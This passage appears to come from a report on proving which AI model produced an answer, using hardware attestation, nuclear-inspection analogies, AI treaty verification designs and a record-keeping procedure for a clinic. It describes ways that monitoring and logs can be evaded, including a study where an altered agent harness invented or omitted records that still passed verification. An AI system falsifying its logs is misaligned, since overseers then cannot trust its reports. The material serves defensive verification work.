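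A signed image can still mislead if somebody changes the scene in front of the lens, so the agency combines cameras with seals on containers and doors. The oldest type of seal is a small metal cap with a unique pattern of marks inside. Inspectors photograph the pattern before they attach the seal and compare it with the photograph after they remove the seal. Electronic seals log each time someone opens them.

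Like an attesting server, these devices produce signed data inside a building that a possible violator controls. But the agency owns its cameras, chooses where to point them and keeps the keys, while the clinic's supplier owns the server that attests. In the treaty dispute, the receipts would be more like a plant operator's own security footage than the agency's.

Even if the agency owns a device, the host can interfere with it. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj in Iran that made centrifuge parts, destroying one of the agency's four cameras there. Iran removed all four. When it showed them to inspectors, the destroyed camera's storage unit was missing. Iranian officials also suggested that the saboteurs had used the cameras to plan the attack. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, brought a camera of the same type to a press conference to explain why that was impossible.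 He then negotiated an agreement to install new cameras.

### How the agency's board judged Iran in June 2025

On June 12, 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. It was the board's first such finding against Iran in almost twenty years.

Most of the evidence came from places where the agency had never had a camera. Inspectors wiped surfaces at sites Iran had not declared as nuclear, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium in the samples. The agency compared these results with satellite images, documents and Iran's explanations, and did not find the explanations credible. Iran replied that the case rested on documents Israel had forged, and suggested that sabotage might explain the particles. The charge of forgery was less damaging because the particles were evidence independent of the documents.

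Signed camera data contributed little to the formal finding. After February 2021, cameras and enrichment monitors installed under the 2015 nuclear deal kept recording, but Iran stopped handing over the data. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment. By May 2025 the agency reported that it could not reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime. Because of this gap, the board had no reassurance about Iran's current program. Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants, where they put the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at about 409 kilograms. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

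An AI inspectorate would face the same division. Receipts from the supplier's declared servers could show that those servers ran model A, but the worst violation would probably happen in an undeclared data center. To find that data center, inspectors would need an equivalent of the wipe samples, such as records of chip sales, unexplained electricity use or an engineer willing to talk.

### Test-ban sensors and the states that read them

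The organization that monitors the 1996 ban on nuclear test explosions leaves its members to decide whether a country has breached the treaty. Its network will have 337 facilities when complete, and about nine in ten are ready. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they collect radioactive particles and gases. Each station signs its data so that the data center in Vienna can detect any alteration in transit.

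Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the International Data Centre in Vienna gives its raw data and its analysis to every member state that wants them. The centre lists events and describes their features, but the treaty leaves the final judgment on what an event was to the states. A government that distrusts the centre's analysts can run the raw data through its own software.

North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013 shows how two kinds of record can be stronger evidence together than either is alone. Seismic stations located the event within hours. The vibrations looked like those of an explosion, but a large chemical explosion can produce similar ones. Fifty-five days later, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected radioactive xenon in proportions consistent with a nuclear test.

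The network depends on the states that host its stations. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site killed several nuclear specialists. Within days, several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data. A Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary, since the treaty has not entered into force. The gap in the data drew attention to the accident, but the signatures could not recover the missing readings.

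### Equipment that both sides have to trust

Both organizations can keep the device in place only if the host allows it. The host fears that the device will collect more than the treaty allows, and the inspector fears that the host has tampered with it. A measure that reassures one side can worry the other. For example, the host cannot see what the device transmits if the inspecting state builds and seals it, but the inspector cannot trust the readings if the host builds it.

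Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, studied how to authenticate data from seismic sensors that the United States hoped to place in the Soviet Union. Encrypted data would have been hard to forge, but the Soviets could not have checked that it contained only seismic readings. A digital signature solved this, because the Soviets could read every message but not forge one. Simmons also noticed that a monitoring state holding the secret key could invent incriminating data, and that a third state could not tell it from real data. He proposed that the device sign with keys from several parties, so that none of them could forge a reading alone. Ordinary AI chips lack this protection, since one company vouches for all the keys.

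Britain and Norway worked on this problem for nuclear warheads. In 2009 they staged a mock dismantling in Norway, in which Norway played a state with nuclear weapons and Britain one without. A weapon's radiation reveals secrets about its design, so the two countries developed an "information barrier", a sealed detector that analyzes the radiation internally and shows only a green or a red light. Their prototype was meant to confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium, but the exercise used a substitute source.

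One way to let an inspector trust a green light from a box that the host has certified is to build many identical boxes and choose one at random. If the host supplies ten, the inspector uses one for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. A host that had rigged one box would have a one-in-ten chance of the inspector choosing it for the measurement. Otherwise, the inspector would take the rigged box apart and catch the host, provided the change was recognizable. The inspector keeps the nine boxes, and the host keeps the one that measured the weapon.

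That last condition is hard to meet with modern chips. In 2013 researchers showed that a manufacturer could weaken a chip's random number generator by altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors, leaving the visible layout unchanged. An inspector who opened such a chip and compared it with the design could miss the sabotage. Electronics with few parts are easier to check, so the British and Norwegian designers kept to them.

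The green light could confirm the presence of plutonium, but the inspectors still had to take on trust that the object on the table was a real warhead from the arsenal. Similarly, a matching hash would mean little unless the two states had recorded model A's hash during the joint safety test.

### Designs for an AI treaty

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate possible agreements by whether states could check them. They judge that states could already verify a deal to pool resources for a shared project. They think nobody can yet reliably verify rules about what data centers compute, but expect that about five years of serious effort would make this possible. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. One of their schemes would add special-purpose hardware to data centers and set up a jointly checked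 facility where states could test models without revealing them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that much of the ideal verification technology does not exist yet, but argue that physical inspections could often replace it.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of evidence, any one of which is meant to be enough to expose a violation. They designed the layers for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A large supplier might reach that scale, but a single clinic's messages never would.

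| Layer | What it could show about the supplier | Why a third state might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Signed receipts for model A | A company in one of the rival states may have made the chip |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Traffic that does or does not fit model A | Somebody may have rigged or bypassed the tap |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for the power used | The estimates are rough |
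| Whistleblowers | An engineer's report of the switch | The accuser may have paid the engineer |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | The host may have told the staff what to say |
| National intelligence | Internal messages about model B | The accuser will hide its sources |

The benefit of several layers depends on how independent they are. If six layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation and failed independently, all six would miss it 1 time in 64. But a government could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews by threatening the supplier's engineers. The other four layers would then all miss the violation 1 time in 16. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to be open to evasion until much more research is done. If those failed too, only national intelligence would remain, and it would miss the violation half the time.

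*Flexible hardware guarantees* take the opposite approach and put most of the trust in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the enclosed processor that Ansari suggests for high-stakes uses. The device would erase its signing key if anyone opened its case. Its design would be public, and every state concerned could watch the supply chain. The device could then sign a statement such as "this model used less than the agreed amount of computation" without revealing the exact figure. A group of states could also jointly control the device's rules.

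A third state could check that signature without joining the inspections, which makes this the simplest evidence to present to a court or a political board. But the state would have to believe that the casing had survived attacks by a government with years to practice on spare copies. It would also have to trust the factory, through its own observers or someone else's. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

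### A design that needs no chip both sides trust

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that neither state will ever trust the other's chips. The design moves the evidence off the AI chip and onto the cables around it. In the clinic's case it would work roughly like this:

1. Devices on the network cables record the traffic into and out of the supplier's servers. They send the accusing state only signed hashes of it, and the supplier stores the traffic itself.
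2. Later, the accusing state picks some of the hashes at random and asks to see what lies behind them.
3. The supplier feeds that traffic into an isolated checking facility on its own premises, which confirms that it matches the hashes.
4. Computers there run the same messages through model A again. Each state relies on its own equipment and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. The facility releases only what the two states agreed to disclose, for example "match" or "no match".

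The accusing state supplies the recording devices, so the host fears spying. A splitter in the optical cable therefore gives the host a copy of everything the devices send out, and the host can recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing else left the building. Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, which they can inspect and replace. Guards and cameras would protect the cabling.

Random checking is efficient when violations are frequent. If model B wrote a share p of the answers, the chance that n random checks would include at least one of them is

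1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The accusing state needs about 3,000 checks to have a 95 percent chance of catching a supplier that used model B for one answer in a thousand, however many answers the supplier produced. But if the supplier sent ten million answers that day, those checks would have a 3 in 10,000 chance of including the patient's message. The system therefore suits a treaty that bans a practice and would help an individual claimant very little, unless her lawyer could ask for a check on one particular message.

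False alarms are a greater danger at this scale. Suppose a memory error or software bug makes one in 10,000 honest checks fail. With 3,000 checks a day, there would be a false alarm on about 26 percent of days. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the states treated every error as a violation, but that dismissing every error would let a cheater pass off violations as malfunctions. The paper recommends testing the system in advance to learn its typical errors and following a fixed procedure in which the host discloses more at each step until the cause is clear, but it leaves the details open.

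The accuser's own computers produce the "no match" result, so a third state would have little reason to believe it if the host's computers reported a match. The third state could gather its own evidence by installing its own recording devices, which Cankaya allows for, or by rerunning the disputed message on its own equipment inside the facility. Either is easier to arrange before a dispute than after one. The design also doesn't cover data centers that the host has kept secret.

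### When a rival made the chip

Most of the clinic's evidence depends on a certificate from the chip's maker. The maker usually has no stake in the outcome of a lawsuit, but in a dispute between rival states, one of them may be able to pressure it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors, but China has no practical way to confirm this. The United States would be just as suspicious of a Chinese chip.

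How much the record proves then depends on which side it helps.

| The chip's maker | The record shows model A and clears the host | The record shows model B and incriminates the host |
|---|---|---|
| A company in the host state | The accuser will suspect that the maker helped to forge it | Strong, because the maker had no reason to invent it |
| A company in the accusing state | Fairly strong, unless the host extracted a signing key | The host will say that the maker forged it |

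Attestations from Nvidia chips could reassure the United States about a Chinese data center more easily than they could reassure China about an American one. Nvidia could not easily disown its own signature. The United States would still worry that the Chinese host had extracted a key, as researchers have done with physical access to a server, and governments have far more resources than those researchers.

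Cankaya's rule is that a state should never trust a processor made outside its own country, even after inspecting it. That rules out both ordinary attestations and the sealed processor that Petrie and colleagues propose, unless each state could build its own. Ansari would accept hardware that makes tampering detectable, the standard that nuclear inspectors apply. But Ansari warns that verification through hardware is practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may fade before the research is finished.

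A third state with no chip industry would have to rely on a foreign processor whatever the design. It could reduce the risk by running the check on chips from both rivals and accepting a result only when both give the same one, since the rivals are unlikely to conspire against it. If the results differed, it would again have to judge which rival to believe.

### What states have agreed so far

Searches up to early December 2026 found no treaty in force that requires attestations, chip monitoring or any other hardware evidence about AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is binding on the states that ratify it, relies on governments' own reports. Ansari found in April 2026 that international proposals on computing power were still concepts or in early negotiation.

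In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that they also began a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. In Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

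They did agree that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An attestation could at most show which software a military computer had loaded, not whether an officer had considered the order or had only pressed a button. Few armed forces would let a rival's inspectors near the machine.

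## Building a record that adjudicators will believe

The clinic and its supplier could have settled many of these questions in their contract. The best-known advice on doing so comes from disputes over bank cards. In *Job v Halifax*, the bank had destroyed data that might have resolved the dispute. Murdoch and Anderson later proposed five principles for systems whose records may be used in court, in *Security Protocols and Evidence* (2014).

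### Five principles from bank cards

**Retention and disclosure.** The operator should be able to disclose all the data a system exchanged, the keys needed to check that data, full documentation and a chain of custody (a record of who has held the evidence). Disclosing the keys is easier with attestation than with bank cards, because the key that checks an attestation is already public.

Designers should write and test the procedures that police, lawyers and expert witnesses will follow. Card evidence had no accepted procedure, so the two sides' experts had to agree on one in each case, which cost the courts money. For the clinic's record, somebody should practice retrieving and verifying an old receipt before a court asks for one.

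The supplier should publish a list of everything in its **trusted computing base**, meaning every part that must work correctly for the evidence to be reliable. In a bank card dispute, this included the card's firmware, the bank's processing and logging systems and even its call center. The supplier should keep the list short and make sure the evidence does not depend on its billing system.

The system should be **failure-evident**, meaning that an attack that defeats it does not also defeat the evidence. A disputed card payment has already passed the usual checks, so repeating them adds little. Murdoch and Anderson wanted a separate log on the card, with its own keys, for use only in disputes. A thief who holds an AI chip's signing key could forge every receipt, so the clinic needs some evidence that cannot be forged with that key.

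Independent experts appointed by the regulator should regularly review the procedures and have access to reports of breaches and vulnerabilities. After researchers publish a firmware flaw, someone other than the supplier should decide which versions are still acceptable for attestation.

Few systems do well on this test. Murdoch and Anderson found that Bitcoin, which publishes every transaction, met two of the five principles and that phone banking met none.

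### Step 1: write the claim

The claim "the service uses model A" is too vague to check. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) requires a claim to name its policy and version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for deciding. The parties fix all of this before anyone sees the evidence. The clinic's contract could specify that weights with a stated fingerprint, under a stated system prompt, will produce every answer the clinic receives in June.

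Under the rule, a claim can be contradicted, supported or undecidable. One authenticated answer from model B contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim is harder because it requires evidence covering every message. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor reports the loss as a separate finding, not as a violation. The contract can still set a price for the loss, as the power-plant rules do with substitute values.

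The clinic should also refuse any clause that makes the supplier's records conclusive. Barclays told the EU in 2002 that its customer contract made the bank's own records conclusive, except for obvious errors.

Official standards don't yet fill these gaps. In September 2026 the international standard for AI logging was still a final draft, and its European counterpart was awaiting approval. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft covers which events to log, how to log them and what to monitor after sale.

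### Step 2: fingerprint whatever can change the answer

The receipt should cover the weights as the server loaded them (after any compression), adapters, the tokenizer, the system prompt, the software and the settings. To repeat an answer that involved random choices, an expert also needs the starting state of the random number generator. Sokolov notes that the seed alone is enough only if the software resets the generator in a fixed way. Deriving the starting state from the nonce the clinic sent also makes it hard for the supplier to re-run a message until it gets the answer it prefers.

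In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) suggests giving every record a fixed number of fields, each holding one hash, and reports that 8 to 12 fields are often enough for clinical and pharmaceutical work. Every record is then the same size, so its length does not reveal whether a patient sent one line or a long history.

The parties also have to decide how often the hardware should attest. Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds for a full attestation of the processor and the GPU. That delay would annoy someone chatting with a model, but attesting each of the clinic's 212 overnight messages would take only about four minutes in total. A busier service could attest at intervals. In tests on AI agents for high-performance computing, *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) found that checking every second detected a change after half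 a second. Checking every ten seconds took five seconds to detect a change but used a tenth as much of the verifier's computing time.

### Step 3: deposit the reference values

The developer of model A is the best source for its fingerprint and should publish a signed, dated list of fingerprints with each release. On the day the clinic tests the model, the clinic should save the fingerprint of the version it tested and give a copy to a neutral party, such as its auditor. Nobody should overwrite an old list, because a court will need the one that applied on the night in question.

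Schnabl and colleagues point out that attestation can also prevent honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model. This works only if the reference value comes from somewhere other than the settings file that contains the mistake.

### Step 4: give the clinic its own record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much a seal adds when one party writes the whole record. They studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and log what they do. None of the 16 frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program. They then altered one harness to omit replies or invent sentences as it wrote the record. All 28 false records passed verification against the harness's hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before.

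Careful reading missed many alterations. One AI reader flagged 49 percent of altered records and 5 percent of clean ones, and a human panel flagged 37 percent and 10 percent. Comparing the harness's log with a second log kept outside it worked much better. In one set of runs, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

The clinic's own program is a natural second writer, since it sends every message and receives every answer. It should choose the nonce, save each message and answer with the time, count them, and keep each answer's receipt. An outside verifier, hired by both parties, should check the raw attestations the same night under written rules. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same work on several makers' hardware, so that each party can later choose which attestation to trust. This increases the privacy risk, because a break in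 any one maker's hardware could leak the data.

### Step 5: save the receipt before sending the answer

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies a service that decides whether an AI agent may take an action. The service writes each decision to a hash chain on disk before replying. Shaw crashed, froze and disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with about 156,000 requests, and the chain contained every decision a client had received.

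Shaw then used a faster setting, which confirms a write before it reaches the disk. Crashes lost the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every chain still passed verification, because losing the newest entries shortens a chain without breaking any of its links.

The full chain also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived late. A supplier's receipt therefore proves that the service prepared an answer, but the clinic's log is needed to show that it arrived.

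Software must also prevent programs from writing to one log at the same time. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that two simultaneous writers silently lost about 10 percent of the records and eight lost 31 percent.

The parties must decide what happens when the system cannot save a receipt. Shaw's client software can refuse the action, or allow it and mark the gap. At the clinic, the safe choice is to withhold the AI's label and alert the nurse on call, because holding the message back without alerting anyone could leave an emergency unread.

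### Step 6: date the record outside the supplier's control

A supplier that holds the only copy of a hash chain can change an entry and recompute every later hash. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a log that detected all 2,000 alterations in testing but has this weakness, and recommends publishing the newest hash somewhere the operator cannot edit it.

A supplier can use a trusted timestamp to prove that a record existed by a certain time. It sends a hash of the record to an outside authority, which adds the time and signs both. In the EU, a qualified timestamp also carries a legal presumption.

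An append-only public log hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. Anyone with the root can recompute a short path of hashes to confirm that the log includes an entry, and can also confirm that a later version of the log still contains everything in the earlier one. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that identify websites, already works this way on a very large scale.

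Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) write in *Agent Flight Recorder* that a timestamp authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler than a public blockchain if the parties can agree in advance on an outsider they both trust. A blockchain suits parties who can't agree on one, and only a 32-byte fingerprint of each batch of events goes on it. The paper reports a measured cost of $2.30 for 100,000 events in batches of 100, or about a quarter of a cent per batch. At that price, publishing one fingerprint an hour would cost the clinic's supplier about $20 a year.

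Entries written since the last publication can still be tampered with, so shorter intervals between publications leave fewer entries exposed. Publishing also does not correct entries that were false when written. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) combines signatures, trusted timestamps and an append-only log, and warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

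### Step 7: decide what to keep, and for how long

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for injury claims. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, which would be a sensible period for receipts too.

Receipts take up little space. The clinic would generate about 774,000 in ten years, and Kao estimates that a million records take up a few gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes for every version the supplier keeps. Data about the model's internal calculations takes the most space. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that saves 1 to 5 megabytes for each request, so that a client can later check blocks of the computation. For the clinic, that is between 77 and 387 gigabytes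 a year, and the parties might agree to delete this data after a year unless somebody complains.

The archive should hold the raw attestations and the verifier's result. It should also hold copies of the chip maker's certificates, the revocation list, the security notices and the verifier's rules as they stood that night, because these change. The supplier should name someone with the authority to stop automatic deletion on the day a complaint arrives.

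### Step 8: record failures and withdrawn keys

Each gap in the record should have its own signed entry giving the start, the end, the number of messages affected and the cause. A gap looks less suspicious if the supplier reports it the same night than if a lawyer finds it two years later.

Automatic security systems can create gaps in the record by shutting down a suspicious machine. Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026) tested this in *CUSTOS* with containers, the small isolated environments in which many cloud programs run. The evidence was lost in all 1,000 trials when the shutdown and the copying started together, but the copy was complete in all 1,000 trials when the shutdown waited for it. In a related comparison, waiting added about 0.14 seconds.

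When a chip maker withdraws a key, the supplier should log the announcement, every receipt signed with the key, and the earliest date someone might have stolen it. Outside timestamps from before that date protect the older receipts, because a thief can sign anything with a stolen key but cannot make the timestamp authority backdate a forgery. Suppliers need to rehearse key withdrawal, because research prototypes often omit it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), for example, leaves it for future work.

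### Step 9: measure how often the record is wrong

The supplier should be able to tell a judge how often the system records model A when model B ran. It can estimate this rate by running model B on an identical server and counting the receipts that name model A. The tests should include outdated settings files, failed updates, restarts, adapters and fallback to another server. If 300 independent tests produce no false "A", the supplier can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent for the conditions it tested.

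Perfect scores in research papers usually measure something narrower than whether a record is accurate. Nakrani, and separately Bindschaedler and colleagues, altered records after the system had written them, and hash chain verification is almost certain to detect such changes. Neither test covers records that were false from the start.

The supplier should also publish its failures. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists six defects found during evaluation. Four have been fixed, one remains open, and one forced a measurement to be withdrawn. A list like this, published before any dispute, would probably help a witness more than a claim of perfection.

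### Step 10: prepare the other side's expert and a witness

The patient's expert should receive the raw files, the verifier's source code, written instructions and a few practice receipts, some of them forged, to confirm that the tool detects the forgeries. The contract should name an independent examiner who can inspect the weights and the private code in confidence. An outsider should try the whole procedure once a year. Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed an evidence package that third parties could check with ordinary tools, but no independent verifier had tried it by September 2026.

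Encryption can limit what the expert sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so the supplier can decrypt the patient's message and leave the other 211 encrypted. However, these keys all derive from one batch key. A court order for that key would expose every message in the batch, so smaller batches would limit how many messages are exposed.

The supplier should name an engineer and a deputy who know the process well enough to sign a certificate under Rule 902 and answer questions about it. Both should take part in the error tests, so they can describe results they saw themselves.

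### Step 11: re-run a random sample

Suppose the supplier secretly sends 1 percent of requests to model B. The clinic picks 300 records at random, and an independent examiner runs those messages through model A again. By the formula from the treaty example, the chance that the sample includes at least one answer from model B is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The supplier must publish the root of its log before the clinic draws the sample. Otherwise, it could repair the selected records and then publish the root. The clinic should draw from its own list of messages, since the supplier's list might omit some.

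The 95 percent figure also holds only if a re-run always exposes model B. With one-word answers it often won't, because both models give most messages the same label. If they disagree on one message in ten, 0.1 percent of records would show a mismatch, and 300 checks would find one only 26 percent of the time. The clinic would then need about 3,000 checks, or the saved internal data described in step 7. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that verifying each request takes 5 to 30 seconds, so 300 checks would take between 25 minutes and two and a half hours.

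Weak checks add up if a cheater has to pass each one separately. *AttestLLM* (2025), a method for models that run on a user's own device, makes ten checks in a long conversation. A cheater has a 61 percent chance of passing one check but a 0.7 percent chance of passing all ten.

As in the treaty example, a clean audit is evidence about general practice. The clinic sends about 77,000 messages a year, so 300 random checks have a 0.4 percent chance of including the patient's message. Substitutions may also be concentrated in a short period. A fallback rule that applies only when the service is overloaded might affect every message on one night and none for the rest of the year. Even if re-runs never missed a substitution, 300 random checks would have only a 56 percent chance of catching that night. One random check every night, or 365 a year, would always catch it.

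A court can still use the audit to judge how likely a switch was before it looks at the disputed receipt.

### What it costs, and the temptation to keep nothing

Measurements from 2026 suggest that the cryptography is cheap and that waiting for the disk is the main delay.

| System | Measured cost | Failure behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | 22 microseconds per event | Detects later changes unless somebody recomputes the whole chain |
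| Kao | 28 microseconds per event on one processor core | Tested only on synthetic events |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Detects edits and deletions, but does not guarantee that every event reached the log |
| Beshane | 27,193 requests a second without waiting for the disk, about 242 with waiting | Stops if a write fails |
| Shaw | About 58 decisions a second per customer on one laptop | Refuses to answer if it cannot save the record |

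Any of these would handle 212 messages a night. The larger expenses are the outside verifier, the examiner, the annual rehearsal and staff time.

An early objection to the five principles also concerned expense. Financial Cryptography's *Why Dispute Resolution is hard* (2014) argued that open specifications and expert procedures would make disputes too expensive for ordinary customers, and called for evidence that a judge could understand at a glance. Murdoch replied that disputes are expensive because no agreed procedure exists, and that routine steps could be automated. Attestation partly supports his view, since a program can check a signature in moments, but the judge will still need somebody to explain what the fingerprint covers.

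Privacy is a more serious problem. Ten years of patients' messages would attract thieves. The clinic already holds the messages as medical records, so the supplier can keep only hashes mixed with a secret value, along with encrypted copies of whatever a re-run requires. Trade secrets also need protection. Financial Cryptography warned that requiring public disclosure could let criminals use the courts to obtain a victim's secrets. Using an independent examiner avoids most of that risk, but the supplier can't promise one until the developer of model A agrees.

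The supplier may still prefer to keep no records, since in an American court never having created a receipt would hurt it less than having one that reads "model B". Financial Cryptography quotes the barrister Stephen Mason as saying that banks in civil cases "have no incentive to reveal such weaknesses". The clinic also has mixed motives, because its log would show that nobody read the message until the afternoon.

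Murdoch and Anderson argue that whoever designs and maintains a system should pay when it fails. The clinic can apply this through a contract that lets it withhold payment for any answer without a receipt and treat that answer as the work of an unapproved model. An honest supplier also benefits, since a reliable record showing that it ran model A could end a false accusation early.

### Checklist

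Before signing the contract:

- Write the claim, the records that will settle it and the rule for deciding.
- Name the outside verifier, the timestamp authority or public log, and the independent examiner.
- Agree what a missing receipt means, and remove any clause that makes one side's records conclusive.
- Get the developer's consent to confidential inspection.

Before the service starts:

- Deposit the fingerprints of the tested model, prompt and settings with a neutral party.
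- Run the error tests and publish the results, including the failures.
- Have an outsider verify a sample receipt from the written instructions alone.
- Name the witness and a deputy.

For every message:

- The clinic sends a fresh nonce and keeps the message, the answer and the receipt.
- The supplier saves the receipt before it sends the answer.
- If it cannot save one, it logs the gap and the nurse on call sees the message.

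Every night, the verifier checks the raw attestations and the clinic compares its count of messages with the number of receipts. Every month, the clinic draws a random sample after the supplier publishes the root of its log. If anyone complains, both sides stop deleting records.

### The clinic's record, corrected

The supplier's original exhibit was a signed record reading "model A". Under this procedure, the file for the same night might look like this (every value is invented):

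| Item | Content | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Number 147 of 212, with its nonce and a hash mixed with a secret value | The clinic's program |
| Model | A hash of all weight files as loaded, matching the list the developer published on March 3 | Measured software, and the developer |
| Instructions | Hashes of system prompt version 7, the tokenizer and the settings, with the generator's starting state | Measured software |
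| Answer | "Routine", with its hash, received at 2:14 a.m. | Measured software, and the clinic's program |
| Hardware | Raw processor and GPU attestations containing the clinic's nonce, with that night's certificates and revocation list | The chips and their makers |
| Check | "Passed", under version 5 of the agreed rules | The outside verifier |
| Date | A timestamp from 2:15 a.m. and a place in the public log | The timestamp authority and the log |
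| Gaps | 209 receipts and three gaps after a restart at 1:10 a.m., with all three messages read by the nurse on call | The supplier and the clinic |
| Witness | The engineer who ran the error tests, and her deputy | The supplier |

The name "model A" is now only a label for a fingerprint that came from someone other than the supplier. The supplier could still have returned model B's answer, but the receipt would show that model A had given the same one. To actually replace model A, the supplier would have had to produce a fingerprint that did not match the developer's list, explain a gap it had not reported that night, or forge evidence held by several outsiders.
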